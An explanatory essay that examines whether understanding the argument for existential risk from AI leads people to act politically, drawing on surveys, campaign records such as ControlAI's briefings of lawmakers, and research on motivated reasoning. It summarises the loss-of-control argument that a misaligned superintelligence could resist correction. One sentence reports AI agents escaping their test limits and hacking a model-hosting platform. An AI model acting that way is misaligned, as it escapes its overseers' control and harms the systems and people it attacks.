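# Does understanding the case for existential risk from AI make people act on it?

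## From hearing an argument to acting on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People who take this risk seriously put much of their effort into explaining it in books, talks and essays, and many hope that a public that understands the danger will press governments to reduce it. Whether explanation has that effect is a question about human behaviour, separate from whether the danger is real. Even campaigners have doubts that explanation is enough. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, written for a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, describes the topic as hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on, and treats these as separate difficulties.

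### The argument and the dispute about it

A risk argument is a chain of reasons for thinking that something could cause great harm. The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with what AI companies are trying to build. According to *The Problem*, an introduction that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, put on its website in 2025, the leading companies say they want to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. Developers may fail to give such a system the goals they intend, and *The Problem* argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. If a system had different goals from its developers and was more capable than they were, they might be unable to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the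 term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, think this will happen by default if anyone builds superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which covers their book.

Informed people reject parts of the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak but still recommends that institutions monitor the capabilities that would make them possible. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions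 the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. So a listener who disagrees with the argument may still have understood it.

### Understanding, belief, salience, support and action

Someone understands a risk argument if they can restate it and explain how its steps connect, whether or not they accept it. The direct way to measure this is to have people write the argument in their own words and score the results. This is slow, so researchers often ask people how familiar they are with the subject instead. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, with the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard. Attendees rated how much they had already heard or read about the arguments,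 from "Nothing at all" to "Expert level". Kestin and Soares concede that such ratings may not match what people know. A person can hear an argument many times without being able to say why one step follows from another. Scored restatements can also mislead, because someone with a good memory can repeat an argument without understanding it.

Belief is judging the conclusion true or likely. Researchers often record it as a probability, and the number depends heavily on the question. Kestin and Soares had people choose among seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who picks 60–80% may still think extinction is unlikely, because the answer also covers disempowerment and assumes that nobody intervenes.

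The format of the answer can matter more than the wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. It is unclear whether either figure reflects what respondents believe. A request for a percentage may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and the list of rare events may have drawn them towards much smaller ones. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns that some people misread "1 in X" figures by taking the bigger denominator for the bigger risk. Many members of the public probably have no stable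 estimate of the risk.

Salience is how much weight a person gives an issue compared with other issues, for example when voting. Pollsters have long measured it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country today, a question George Gallup devised in the 1930s. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, put four versions of the question to randomly chosen parts of a national sample in 2009. Only 1% named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem today. The share rose to 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It reached 25%, more than for any other problem, when respondents had to name the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the four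 versions. A future threat that crosses borders, as AI risk is for most people who worry about it, will therefore look negligible on Gallup's wording even if it might look large on another.

It is also unclear whether such answers measure the weight people give an issue at all. Some pollsters ask for the most important "issue" instead of "problem", and Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, conclude that the replies mostly reflect how bad people think a problem currently is. A more direct approach is to ask people how important an issue is to them personally and then check whether it affects their vote more. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly*, tried this on American presidential elections from 1980 to 2008. In 48 cases, they could check whether closeness to a candidate on an issue mattered more to voters who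 called the issue important. It clearly did in eight, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. People who tell a pollster that they care about AI may therefore vote much as they would have anyway.

Policy support means saying in a survey that one favours a measure. This takes little effort, and respondents don't have to give up a rival measure. In a second survey by Yeager and colleagues, 76% of Americans wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into serious future problems, but the question attached no cost to that effort. Support does not require much belief either. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names no particular measure, which makes it still easier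 to endorse. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the attendees whom Kestin and Soares tracked agreed with it, although 43% of them put the probability of catastrophe below 40%. These answers are consistent, since one can want protection against an unlikely disaster. In a national poll of July 2023, which they cite for comparison, 70% of American voters agreed. Yet Rethink Priorities reports that when the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, asked people to name extinction threats themselves, only about 7% of its American respondents mentioned AI. The samples differ, but a gap this wide suggests that many people endorse the concern when it is presented to them but seldom think of it otherwise.

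Political action means doing something that takes time or money or risks one's reputation, such as voting on the issue, signing a petition, writing to a representative, donating or protesting. Many surveys record only what people say they will do, and usually more people say they will act than do, a difference known as the intention-action gap. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instead measured what people did. Participants who said they were willing to sign a real petition had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, accept updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. Anyone who gave up on the way counted as not having signed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise describes an experiment that measured real donations to charity.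 These measures are better than stated intentions, but they cover some of the less demanding forms of political action. Signing a petition takes a minute and poorly predicts who will spend a year of evenings on a campaign.

### A thousand listeners

As an invented example of how the steps combine, suppose 1,000 people hear the argument about AI. Of these, 600 can restate it, 300 believe it, 60 rank it among their main issues, and 6 act.

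| Step | People | Share of the row above | People who would act if nobody dropped out at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the argument | 1,000 | | |
| Can restate it | 600 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Believe it | 300 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Rank it among their main issues | 60 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Act | 6 | 0.1 | 60 |

Each share is the proportion of people completing the previous step who also complete this one. The share of the original audience that acts is the product of these shares, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or six in a thousand. Policy support has no row because people can favour a rule on AI at any point in the chain, including before they have heard the argument.

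The last column gives the largest possible gain from improving one step alone. Perfect explanation would raise the number of people who act from 6 to 10, while perfect mobilisation, or getting everyone who already agrees with the argument to act, would raise it to 60. But mobilisation may not be the better use of effort, since only 0.1 of those who agree now act, and that share may be low because it is hard to raise.

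Raising one share can also lower another. Suppose a clearer explanation increases the number who can restate the argument from 600 to 900. If the extra 300 believed, cared and acted at the old rates, the number who act would rise from 6 to 9. But the extra 300 may be less interested, and if none of them comes to believe the argument, the share who believe falls from one half to one third and the number who act stays at 6. A frightening talk could double the number who believe without increasing the number who act, if it left people feeling powerless and so halved the share of concerned people who act. PauseAI describes this powerlessness among people who take the risk seriously. Social scientists call its opposite efficacy, the belief that one's own action, or one's group's, can change the outcome.

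The idea of such a chain is old in the study of persuasion. The social psychologist William McGuire divided the path from exposure to lasting habit into twelve steps, each of which depends on success at all the earlier ones, according to The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*. Even if nine in ten people passed each step, only about 28 in a hundred would complete all twelve. The Communication Initiative adds that a campaign cannot be stronger than its weakest link. It is usually a good deal weaker, because the shares of people who pass each step multiply. In the earlier example, fewer than one person in a hundred completes the whole chain, although one in ten passes its weakest step.

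The product leaves out people who act without understanding. Some people sign a petition because a friend asks. Some voters adopt the position of a candidate they already favour, which Leeper and Robison raise as a reason to distrust simple links between opinions and votes. In the petition experiments, the versions of the conversation that participants said taught them most also shifted attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. The correlation with signing was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared just fifteen versions there and feeling that one has learned something is a rough measure of understanding.

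Suppose that 4 of the 400 listeners who cannot restate the argument also act, bringing the total to 10. Then the same share of each group has acted, 1% of those who understand (6 of 600) and 1% of those who do not (4 of 400), so understanding has made no visible difference. A count of informed activists alone would have missed this because it includes no comparison with uninformed people. Even if the two rates had differed, the difference could have come from something else, such as an interest in politics that leads people both to follow arguments and to sign petitions.

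### What the evidence can show about cause

A randomised experiment deals with that last difficulty. Researchers choose at random who receives a message, so the groups with and without it are alike on average in everything else. The difference in outcome between them is the treatment effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems try to persuade British adults to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. This is strong evidence that the conversations caused people to sign, at least among those paid to take part. It is weaker evidence about why they signed, because researchers can't randomly assign who understands an argument. Even a good experiment therefore leaves room for disagreement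 about how the conversations led to signatures.

Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people at the Harvard event. These respondents' average probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The talk is the most likely reason for a change within about an hour. But the survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people who have just heard a speaker make his case may feel some pressure to agree with him. The survey also measured only opinions, and nobody recorded whether any attendee later wrote a letter.

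An opinion poll of a representative sample gives a better estimate of how many people hold a view, and repeated polls show whether that number is changing, but polls are poor evidence of cause. If people who know more about AI also worry more about it, the knowledge may have caused the worry, or the worry may have led them to read about AI. Pollsters can test for cause only by building an experiment into the poll. Yeager and colleagues did this by varying the wording of their questions, but such an experiment measures only the effect of the wording.

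Election results, by contrast, record what millions of people did. But each voter casts a single secret ballot that reflects many issues, party loyalties and personalities, so a candidate who warned about AI could win even if the electorate never noticed the warning. Leeper and Robison faced this problem in their historical data, where party and policy go together, so they added an experiment with invented candidates whose parties and positions they set at random. It confirmed that the issues people call important carry little extra weight, though it was conducted in a survey and without a campaign.

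### Four views of what moves people

Four views of how an argument leads to political action differ on which of the shares matters most, and on whether the chain is the right picture at all. The information view is that people fail to act because they do not know or grasp the danger, and will act once they do. Its general form is the deficit model, which attributes the gap between public and expert attitudes to the public's lack of knowledge. The group loyalty and trust view is that people judge a risk by where their own group stands and by who is warning them, so they will understand a clear explanation from the wrong speaker but not believe it. The nearby harms view is that people act on what threatens their own work, children or neighbourhood, and that extinction remains too remote to be salient even to those who believe in the risk. The organisation view is that people act when a group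 asks them to, gives them something to do and makes success seem possible, and that many of them learn the argument afterwards, if at all.

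## The view that people who understand the danger will act

On the information view, governments do little about extinction risk from AI because few voters and officials have heard the argument properly. One of the fullest statements of this view is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI. The author guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and considers this the main reason they are not worried. The author also thinks more research would add little, because serious regulation using measures that experts already know would probably remove most of the risk. One such measure is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The American government's AI Action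 Plan mentions screening, but the United States still does not require it.

The post sorts policymakers into four levels: knowing that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it themselves, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when that means some personal sacrifice. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). That number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. Only about three members have reached the top level. The others may not yet understand the argument well enough, as the information view holds, or they may understand it and not think it worth a fight, and a count of public remarks can't show which.

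The author also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The word "cyber" appears in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Some of this omission is caution rather than ignorance. The same post describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had earlier signed a public call for limits on AI. They knew the argument but named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading. Their silence helps to explain why officials have not heard the argument. Officials also hear a great deal from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

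### The campaigns built on this view

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, calls the problem an "awareness gap". Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, argues that countries will not make the serious sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence "without genuine understanding and conviction", and that awareness among decision makers and the public is the necessary first step. The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group behind the survey in the previous section, was founded on a similar idea and tries to reduce extinction risk by informing public debate. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for general readers in the hope that people and leaders who understood the danger would agree to stop the race to superintelligence.

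PauseAI agrees that nothing can be done unless people take the risk seriously, and it asks those who do to write letters, protest, donate or join a community. But it is less confident that people who understand the risk will act, and observes that most people who learn about extinction risks carry on with their days as if they had learned nothing.

These campaigns try to convince either the officials who make decisions or enough voters that officials would suffer politically for doing nothing. In the second case, the officials need not understand the argument at all. ControlAI does both. It briefs lawmakers and offers an online tool for writing to them, and Andrea reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages. This is better evidence than survey answers, but it does not show how many people heard the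 argument and wrote to nobody, or how many of the writers were already active in politics.

The claim that the argument tends to move people who hear it rests partly on experience. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson concluded from conversations with friends and family that sceptics mostly didn't know what the risks were, rather than disputing them. He then had 100 Americans read a short text, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned, though he had no comparison group that read nothing.

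The head of CeSIA expects much less from any one conversation. The post cites experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Its author concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff will change almost nothing, and recommends that several respected people make the same case independently. That may well work, but it gives up part of the information view, because an official who is persuaded when a third respected person raises the subject may understand it no better than before and may simply trust the people raising it.

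AI companies are a difficult case for this view. The heads of several leading companies have publicly called the risk of extinction a global priority, so they presumably know about it. Yet *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says these companies neglect even basic precautions, and attributes this to competition. If competition can stop an informed company from acting, it may stop an informed government too, and the post lists the pressure on states to accelerate among the causes of inaction. A defender can answer that a government can bind all its companies at once, and that governments can bind one another by treaty, which no single company can do. If that is right, understanding matters most among people who can change the rules, which is a good reason to brief lawmakers.

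### What happened when ControlAI briefed lawmakers

In late 2024, ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians it did not know, offering to brief them on extinction risk and asking them to sign a statement. When it first showed the statement to a few members of parliament (MPs) and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by one of ControlAI's advisers. They were wrong, as more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. Campaigners who avoid the subject for fear of ridicule may be making the same mistake.

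The latest count, on ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, is undated. It gives more than 400 lawmakers briefed in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada. These figures don't give an overall rate of support, because the 400 includes lawmakers in the United States and Germany, for which the website gives no number of supporters. For Britain alone, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about 48.5% of politicians who had not backed the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories and a little over 160 meetings. If each meeting was with a different politician who had not yet signed, about 78 signatures came from meetings and the other 47 or so came some other way, such as by email.

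With about three advisers, ControlAI gathered signatures unusually fast, at roughly 94 a year. Of the eight British campaigns that lgonza chose for comparison, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gathered about 87 a year, and Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, about 45. Both had advantages that ControlAI lacked, such as well-connected founders or an issue that Parliament already took seriously. But the campaigns asked for different things, so their signatures are not directly comparable. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

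A lawmaker can sign the statement and still think extinction very unlikely. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action against the risk of extinction. That report is true whether or not they are right, so a sceptic could sign it. By signing, lawmakers also agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. This could explain why half of the lawmakers sign after a briefing even if a single conversation barely changes what people believe. Signing is still a mild form of political action, because lawmakers do it in public and put some of their reputation at stake.

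ControlAI has no comparison group of similar lawmakers it did not brief, so nobody can say how many signatures the briefings caused. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more interested in the issue than those who ignore the invitation. Some might have taken it up anyway, since news about AI multiplied over the same months. ControlAI also says that once it had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and that MPs found it easier to join when colleagues they trusted were involved. Some of the later signatures may be due more to those colleagues than to any explanation of the danger.

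lgonza concedes that it is hard to know what would have happened without the campaign, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause, because lawmakers in no other country had acknowledged the risk of extinction so strongly. This has some force, and more now that Canadian lawmakers have signed up after ControlAI began briefing there. But Britain was a favourable place to start. It had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, it had a government institute testing advanced AI, and its government had already promised the regulation that the statement demands.

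ControlAI could have learned more about its campaign's effect with little extra effort. Its three advisers could not meet every lawmaker at once, so they could have invited lawmakers in random order and, after six months, compared those they had invited with those still waiting. The invited group would have to include lawmakers who declined, or the comparison would again be skewed by those who were already interested. If briefed lawmakers won over colleagues who were still waiting, the comparison would understate the campaign's effect, but it would still be far more informative than a conversion rate.

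Some supporters have gone further than signing. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Out-Law News, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, reports that ControlAI drew up the bill and that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

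By the start of December Burnham was himself warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and calling for an international agreement to keep humans in control. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. It also mentions a recent cyberattack on the department that pays benefits, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. Parliament had been reacting to incidents too. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, opens with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The British record does not show whether briefings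 or incidents mattered more to officials.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about all this, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." As a result, the adviser now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting. So even ControlAI's briefings both inform listeners and give them something to do, and it is hard to say how many signatures the information alone would have produced.

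### The deficit model and its test

Scientific institutions have had similar hopes for explaining science to the public. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, the report of a working group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group argued that wider understanding of science would make the country more prosperous and improve public and private decisions, and it told scientists that they had a duty to communicate with the public. Critics later said that such efforts assumed ignorance makes people wary of science, and they called this assumption the "deficit model".

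Promoters of public understanding usually hoped that knowledge would make people less afraid of new technology, whereas the AI campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI expect it to make people more afraid. Both assume that the public would agree with the experts if it knew what they know. This assumption is harder to apply to AI, because the experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely.

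Nick Allum, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues (2008) carried out the broadest test of the deficit model in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They combined 193 nationally representative surveys, conducted in 40 countries since 1989, that had measured both what people knew about science and what they thought of it. Such surveys test knowledge with short factual questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses or whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Allum and colleagues found that people who knew more had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, even after adjusting for other differences between respondents. The correlation was about 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

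A correlation of 0.08 is very small. Knowledge is associated with less than 1% of the variation in attitudes (0.08 squared is 0.0064). If both knowledge and attitudes follow bell curves, about 52 or 53 in every 100 people in the better-informed half would be more favourable to science than the typical person, compared with 47 or 48 in every 100 in the worse-informed half. Knowing only someone's quiz score would therefore barely help in guessing their attitude.

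The surveys covered attitudes to science in general and to particular subjects, including nuclear power, genetic medicine and genetically modified food. The relationship between knowledge and approval varied little between countries but a good deal between fields. A result for one technology is therefore a poor guide to another, and none of these surveys asked about extinction from AI. They also don't establish whether knowledge leads to approval, since people who like science may learn more about it.

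Defenders of the information view can reasonably reply that general knowledge of science is different from knowledge of a particular argument. Knowing that antibiotics do not kill viruses does not help anyone understand why a capable AI might resist correction, and a person could fail the whole quiz and still follow that argument perfectly well. A weak correlation for general knowledge therefore leaves room for a strong one for knowledge of the argument. The meta-analysis counts against a general faith in education, but much less against the claim that this particular argument persuades those who hear it.

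But this reply goes too far if campaigners assume that everyone who rejects the argument has not heard it properly, because then no evidence could count against their view. Wilson comes close to this when he puts scepticism down to a lack of understanding. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* avoids this mistake by granting that some officials have discussed the argument and dismissed it, and that some clever people, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun and many economists, disagree. A fair test has to measure understanding separately from agreement, which can be done by scoring how accurately people restate the argument.

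If understanding is measured that way, the view makes testable predictions. People who can restate the argument should be more concerned than people of similar education and political interest who cannot, and should do more, such as writing to a representative or giving money. People chosen at random to hear the argument should end up more concerned and more active than people who did not hear it. Andrea's more cautious claim, that awareness is a necessary first step, is consistent with many informed people not acting, but it still predicts that nearly all of those who do act will be able to say what the danger is.

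## The view that people judge a risk by their group and by whom they trust

According to the group loyalty and trust view, people who understand the argument about AI may or may not come to worry about it, depending on what their friends think and who is warning them. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his collaborators developed the best-known version, cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to see dangers in ways that fit their groups' values.

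### Why agreeing with one's friends can be rational

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, start from the premise that a person's opinion about a risk can affect their social life but has practically no effect on the risk itself. Colleagues may shun an oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax.

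Suppose a policy would save a voter's life, and changing her mind raises the chance that it is adopted by one in 100 million. If she values her life at $10 million, changing her mind is worth ten cents to her, and she would be foolish to lose a friend over it. But if the policy would also save 300 million fellow citizens, and she cares about each of them as much as herself, changing her mind is worth $30 million. The argument therefore works for people who mainly consider their own interests, but may fail for the unusually altruistic people who join campaigns against extinction.

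Kahan and colleagues think that people don't need to make this calculation, because they unconsciously seek out and credit information that suits their group. They also think that people who reason well are better at finding such information and at explaining away the rest. When everyone does this, each person keeps their friends, but society is slow to agree about a danger that threatens all of them. The theory applies to believers as much as to sceptics. An engineer at an AI company might lose standing among colleagues for saying that AI could kill everyone, as might a member of a campaign group for doubting it.

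If people follow their group because being wrong does them no harm, they should stop when a mistake could hurt them, as it could in a hurricane. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes research that used smartphone locations to see who left home in Florida during a hurricane in 2017. Residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow the advice to evacuate than residents of Democratic-leaning ones, and earlier hurricanes had shown no such gap. This behavior suggests that loyalty or distrust can outweigh even a serious personal risk, and that the purely rational version of the theory is too simple.

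### Climate change and the widening gap

Kahan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Respondents rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. They took an eight-question science quiz and a longer test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. One numeracy question asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12% correctly answered five cents.

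Twelve further questions measured values. Six were about equality, such as whether society would be better off if wealth were distributed more equally, and six were about how far government should limit people's choices for the common good. The average rating of the climate risk was 3.15 among "hierarchical individualists", who scored in the top half on both hierarchy and individualism, and 7.4 among "egalitarian communitarians", who scored in the bottom half on both.

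Across the whole sample, people with higher scores for science literacy or numeracy were very slightly less worried (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, respectively). If ignorance explained the low ratings, they should have been more worried. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Converted to the 0-to-10 scale, the regression's estimated gap between typical members of the two groups is about 4.7 points among people with low scores and 5.6 among people with high scores.

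The gap between people with different values widens as test scores rise, but only slightly compared with the size of the gap itself. Values account for nearly 30% of the variation in perceived risk, and allowing their influence to grow with test scores accounts for about another 0.3%. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that values matter than that skill makes them matter more. Kahan and colleagues also call their explanation provisional and say it needs experimental testing.

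The same respondents also rated nuclear power, and those results fit the information view better. People with higher scores were less worried in both groups, but the drop was larger among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened again. Someone one standard deviation above the average score rated the risk about 0.8 points lower than an average scorer with typical values. Evidently, group values and knowledge can both correlate with opinion on the same issue.

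### Issues that divide the educated and issues that do not

In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern on six issues, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They measured education in three ways: by highest qualification, by whether the person had taken science courses at school and college, and by score on a science quiz. The table shows on how many of these measures the gap between liberals and conservatives, or between religious liberals and fundamentalists, was clearly wider among the more educated.

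| Issue | Wider political gap (of 3 measures) | Wider religious gap (of 3 measures) |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 3 | 2 |
| Human evolution | 3 | 2 |
| The Big Bang | 2 | 2 |
| Climate change | 2 | 0 |
| Nanotechnology | 0 | 0 |
| Genetically modified food | 0 | 0 |

The climate result comes from only 141 people, so it adds little to the earlier survey. The last two rows matter more for AI. Both concern new technologies that companies sell and some people fear, yet more educated Americans were no further apart on them than others. Under cultural cognition, we would expect people suspicious of commerce to fear both technologies and admirers of commerce to defend them. Values alone do not seem to make opinions about a technology a sign of group membership. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people are more likely to know when their political or religious community has taken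 a side, and that these communities had not yet taken sides on genetically modified food.

They also allow that educated people may take more extreme positions because they are more confident, whether or not they know more. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. On the five issues where they could include trust in the analysis, people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to agree with it, and this held about equally for liberals and conservatives. Trust in a source therefore seems to matter apart from loyalty to a party or a church.

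### Taking positions from leaders

The political scientist John Zaller argues that people learn which side their group has taken from politicians and commentators, if they are paying attention. As the Social Science Research Council summarises his account, people differ greatly in how much political news reaches them, and only those who know something about politics can tell which messages conflict with their own outlook. Most people also have no fixed opinion on a given issue and build an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. That would help explain why the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI change so much with the format of the answer.

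Zaller describes two resulting patterns in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. When leaders agree, more politically aware people are more likely to support the leaders' position, whatever their party. Zaller's opening example is President Nixon's sudden decision in 1971 to control wages and prices, which commentators across the political spectrum praised although it broke with his own administration's policy. When leaders disagree, the most aware people move furthest apart, because they hear both sides and know which one is theirs. People who ignore politics hear too little to move far in either direction.

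An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates the change with the Vietnam War. In 1964, support for the war rose with awareness among both hawks and doves. By 1970, after leaders had split, it still rose with awareness among hawks but fell among doves. The lecture also presents a revision by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who argues that citizens can infer the "correct" position for someone like them instead of waiting for a leader to state it. If he is right, one party's leaders could divide the public even if the other side said nothing, because voters who dislike them would take the opposite view.

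Experiments confirm that people judge an argument partly by who it is attributed to. Bayes and colleagues describe one in which Americans read arguments for and against drilling for oil, some attributed to Democrats and some to Republicans. Republicans rated an argument as weak when it was attributed to Democrats but better when the same argument was attributed to Republicans, and Democrats showed the opposite bias. Bayes and colleagues also cite a survey in which 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. At least half of those who knew the scientists' view did not share it, and telling them about it again would not have given them any new information.

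In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller kept his model of how people receive and accept messages, but wrote that his earlier book had given too much importance to survey answers that leaders can shape. He wrote that it had also neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily change and that citizens may be unable to put into words. A voter might repeat her party's line on AI to a pollster and still turn against the party if she lost her job to AI. Survey answers could then divide along party lines well before votes did.

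### Do skilled reasoners bend the evidence?

Kahan and other colleagues tested the claim that better reasoners are more biased in an experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants read the results of an invented study in a two-by-two table. Suppose crime fell in 220 cities with a gun ban and rose in 80, while it fell in 100 cities without a ban and rose in 20. A hasty reader sees the 220 and concludes that the ban worked. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 83% of those without one, so the ban looks harmful. Some participants saw figures about gun control and others about a skin cream, and the researchers randomly varied which conclusion was correct.

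Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, as if they checked the arithmetic only when they disliked their first impression. The most numerate participants were therefore the most divided. The result became famous, but other researchers have had trouble repeating it. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found that politics biased how people read the data, but did not find that it biased numerate people more. In emails printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that calling their study a failed replication was misleading because its sample differed in size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology.

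That objection was fair, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed their study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, to meet it. They recruited 2,355 people, twice the original sample, from a representative national panel that one of the original authors had confirmed was suitable. They tested participants on gun control and four other divisive topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. The paper lists ten earlier attempts to reproduce the original finding, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

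Even the general bias does not appear everywhere. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans similar tables about subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and found no reliable difference between the parties. These experiments suggest that politics biases people somewhat on some subjects, and that ability probably does not make the bias worse. This removes the main experimental support for Kahan's claim about skilled reasoners. The surveys in which educated people are further apart now need another explanation.

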